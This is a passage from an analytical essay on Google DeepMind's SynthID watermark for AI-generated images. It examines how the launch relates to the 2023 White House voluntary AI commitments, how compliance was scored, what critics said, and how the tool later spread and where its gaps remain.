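The press immediately linked the launch to the White House commitment. Silicon UK's *Google DeepMind Trials Watermarks For AI Images* opened by reporting that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was "making good on its commitment" to voluntary safeguards. Google did not mention the White House in the DeepMind announcement, Pichai's keynote or Google Cloud's two blog posts that day.

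Google later linked SynthID to the White House commitments. Its undated progress report, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, lists the SynthID beta under the fifth commitment. On 8 November 2023, ten weeks after the launch, Google representative Dave Vorhaus presented the tool to a US Senate forum on elections as part of the company's answer to election misinformation. In *Written statement of Dave Vorhaus, Google* (2023), he described SynthID as "in line with the voluntary commitments". He also wrote that Google was releasing it to a limited number of Vertex AI customers, so most people still could not use it.

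The promise probably didn't cause Google to develop SynthID. Hayes and colleagues had described a related watermark in 2020, and Google had said at its I/O conference in May 2023 that it was building watermarking into its models. When Google joined the commitments, it wrote in *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* that it would "soon" add watermarking and metadata to its latest generative models. The five weeks between the promise and the launch would also have been a very short time to train and test such a system from scratch. The promise may still have affected when Google released SynthID, or how much attention the launch got.

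Google's progress report makes the commitment's effect harder to judge because it mixes old and new work. It listed four steps under the fifth commitment, including the statement at I/O, which Google made two months before the commitment. The others were SynthID, a disclosure rule for election advertisements, and joining a framework for synthetic media from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether they behaved differently because of it, but Google's list doesn't show this.

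### Google's score

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of whether companies kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored the items separately and agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, behind only OpenAI with 25 and Anthropic with 24. It passed all four that concerned the fifth commitment. The study did not score the launch, so the last column below compares it with the same indicators:

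| Indicator | Evidence for Google's pass | SynthID in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark or provenance for audio | SynthID | Images only |
| Watermark or provenance for images | SynthID | Optional, for some Imagen customers |
| Tool to check content | SynthID | For selected customers |
| Work with industry on standards | Partnership on AI framework | Not part of the release |

On launch day, SynthID would probably have earned Google the points for images and for a checking tool. The companies had promised to develop such tools but had not said who should be able to use them, so even a tool available only to a few customers could count. SynthID would not have earned the point for audio.

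The evidence that Google met the standards part of the commitment is rather weak. In Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Google to Join Framework for Collective Action on Synthetic Media*, Google's Laurie Richardson said the company would help develop "best practices", but the commitment called for a technical framework. Google had a better claim by the time of the study because it had joined the C2PA steering committee in February 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Big Tech’s watermarking plans are some welcome good news* (2024).

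Fourteen of the 16 companies also got a perfect score on this commitment, but eight of those made no audio or image models, so the researchers passed them by default. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still the highest result for any commitment. Apple was the only company to score zero.

The indicators show whether a company had a watermark, but not how well it worked or how many of the company's images carried it. The companies had promised "robust" mechanisms, but the researchers relied on company documents and did not test the watermarks. A watermark that every user receives could earn the same point as one that a few customers can switch on.

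The four indicators also leave out the promised identifier. At launch, SynthID covered only Imagen, so detecting the watermark was enough to identify the model. Once Google used the same watermark for several models and other companies adopted it, detection alone no longer identified the model, and the identifier would have to come from the payload or metadata.

### Was watermarking a good test of voluntary promises?

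A week after the White House announcement, the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng argued in *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!* that most of the promises were too vague to measure and that companies could declare success without doing much new. He considered watermarking the exception because it was concrete, and therefore saw it as a test of whether voluntary regulation could work.

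Ng was right that this promise was easier to check than most. Anyone could see that Google had released a watermark, whereas it is hard to say what would count as "empowering trust and safety teams", part of another promise. Still, outsiders could not tell in 2023 how many Imagen pictures carried the watermark or how often the detector was wrong, and Google had not promised to publish either figure.

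A year after the companies made their commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as "patchy". Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53% across all 16 companies. MIT Technology Review had earlier asked the seven original signatories about their progress and, according to Wang and colleagues, found more evidence of technical steps such as watermarking than of information sharing and public reporting. Google's watermark fits this pattern. A company can sell a watermark as a product feature, but it gains less commercially from publishing the watermark's error rates.

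### What outsiders said at the launch

Some early coverage made the tool sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind unveils tool to watermark and detect AI-generated images* (2023) began by saying users could identify whether an AI model had produced a picture, although the tool could recognise only watermarked Imagen images. PC Gamer's *Google begins trialling tool that adds a watermark to AI-generated images* pointed out this limit.

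Outside researchers were more cautious. McKay reports in *Google DeepMind Launches SynthID, a Groundbreaking Watermarking Tool for AI-Generated Images* that Ben Zhao of the University of Chicago doubted the mark would last, saying that few watermarks, if any, had stayed robust over time. Someone trying to pass off a deepfake as real, or a real photograph as fake, would also do more than crop the picture or change its colours. Google's later test results don't answer this objection, because the published detection rates are for ordinary edits.

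Readers on Slashdot raised similar doubts. One predicted that a removal tool would appear within five minutes, and another suggested randomising the least significant bit of every colour channel. That would change each colour value by at most one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. SynthID-O's strong results against added noise suggest that this change would be too small to remove the watermark, at least in the later version. Another reader asked why anyone who wanted to deceive would add a watermark at all, which is harder to answer.

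McKay also reported that Claire Leibowicz, who led work on AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI, saw SynthID as a useful step that would not solve the problem alone. She wanted developers to share what worked and what didn't. Google was slow to do this for images, publishing its detailed paper only in 2025.

Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thought watermarking would reduce misuse much more if every image generator had it. McKay also objected that SynthID was proprietary and only Google could add or detect the marks. Both points were fair in 2023, when most Google customers had no access. Google has since done more to make SynthID widely available than to address doubts about deliberate removal of the watermark.

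### From one model to many

Google first extended SynthID to more of its own products, announcing in February 2024 that all images from its new Gemini tools would carry the watermark, according to MIT Technology Review. This partly answered the Slashdot reader's objection, because people using those tools no longer had to opt in to the watermark. However, someone intending to deceive could still use a different generator.

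In May 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced versions for text and video. The video version marks every frame with a method based on the existing image and audio watermarks, so Google had also covered audio by then. The text version went beyond the White House promise and uses a different method. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), a language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or part of a word, and SynthID adds its mark during this process instead of changing the finished text.

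Google made the text watermark open source, so any developer could build it into a model, but it has offered the image watermark only to chosen partners. The criticism that the tool is proprietary therefore still partly applies, though an open image detector would also help attackers.

The first partner Google named was the chip company NVIDIA, whose Cosmos models generate video. *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 post introducing the verification portal, also announced a partnership with GetReal Security, a content verification firm, so that others could detect the watermarks. By July 2026 the partners included Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026). OpenAI, whose DALL-E 2 was the White House's example for image generation in 2023, now puts Google's watermark in its own images.

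By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, according to Gowal and colleagues. The system could therefore run on a very large scale, but the total counts each frame of a video separately. At 24 frames a second, an eight-second clip adds 192, so about 52 million such clips would be enough to reach ten billion. The total also doesn't show what share of Google's generated images carried the mark.

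Google DeepMind began watermarking images before the public could check for the watermark. It now offers checks through Gemini, Google Search and the Chrome browser, as well as the standalone platform it opened to everyone in October 2026, more than three years after the White House commitment. The commitment set no date for a public checker, so Google did not miss a deadline. But the stated purpose of the fifth promise was to help users recognise AI-generated content, and the 2023 release did not help most people do this.

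Google also signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content on 24 July 2026. Massin said this continued Google's work on SynthID and C2PA. The following month, new rules in the EU and California began requiring AI companies to offer detection tools. In 2023 the companies had said they intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. They did not say whether rules in Europe or a single US state would be enough, so it is unclear whether Google's promise still applies.

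### Images that carry no mark

The biggest remaining gap, which Luccioni and the Slashdot reader identified, is that SynthID can't recognise a picture from a generator that doesn't use it. A person who wants to deceive has a reason to choose such a generator.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 10,000 pictures with AI, 8,000 of them on services that add a watermark. Of the 100 pictures meant to deceive, 80 are deliberately made with a generator that doesn't add one. A perfect watermark detector would recognise 80% of all the pictures but only 20% of the deceptive ones. Wide adoption can therefore do much less against deception than the share of marked images suggests.

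Google now wants Congress to require generative AI services to use watermarks "like SynthID" and signed provenance standards like C2PA, as it argued in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. Google has an interest in this, since it already has a watermark that other companies could adopt. But the proposal also acknowledges a real weakness of the 2023 approach, which could bind only companies that chose to sign.

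A law would work best against commercial services, where the company controls each picture before the user receives it. It would be harder to enforce on people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because they can skip the watermarking step.
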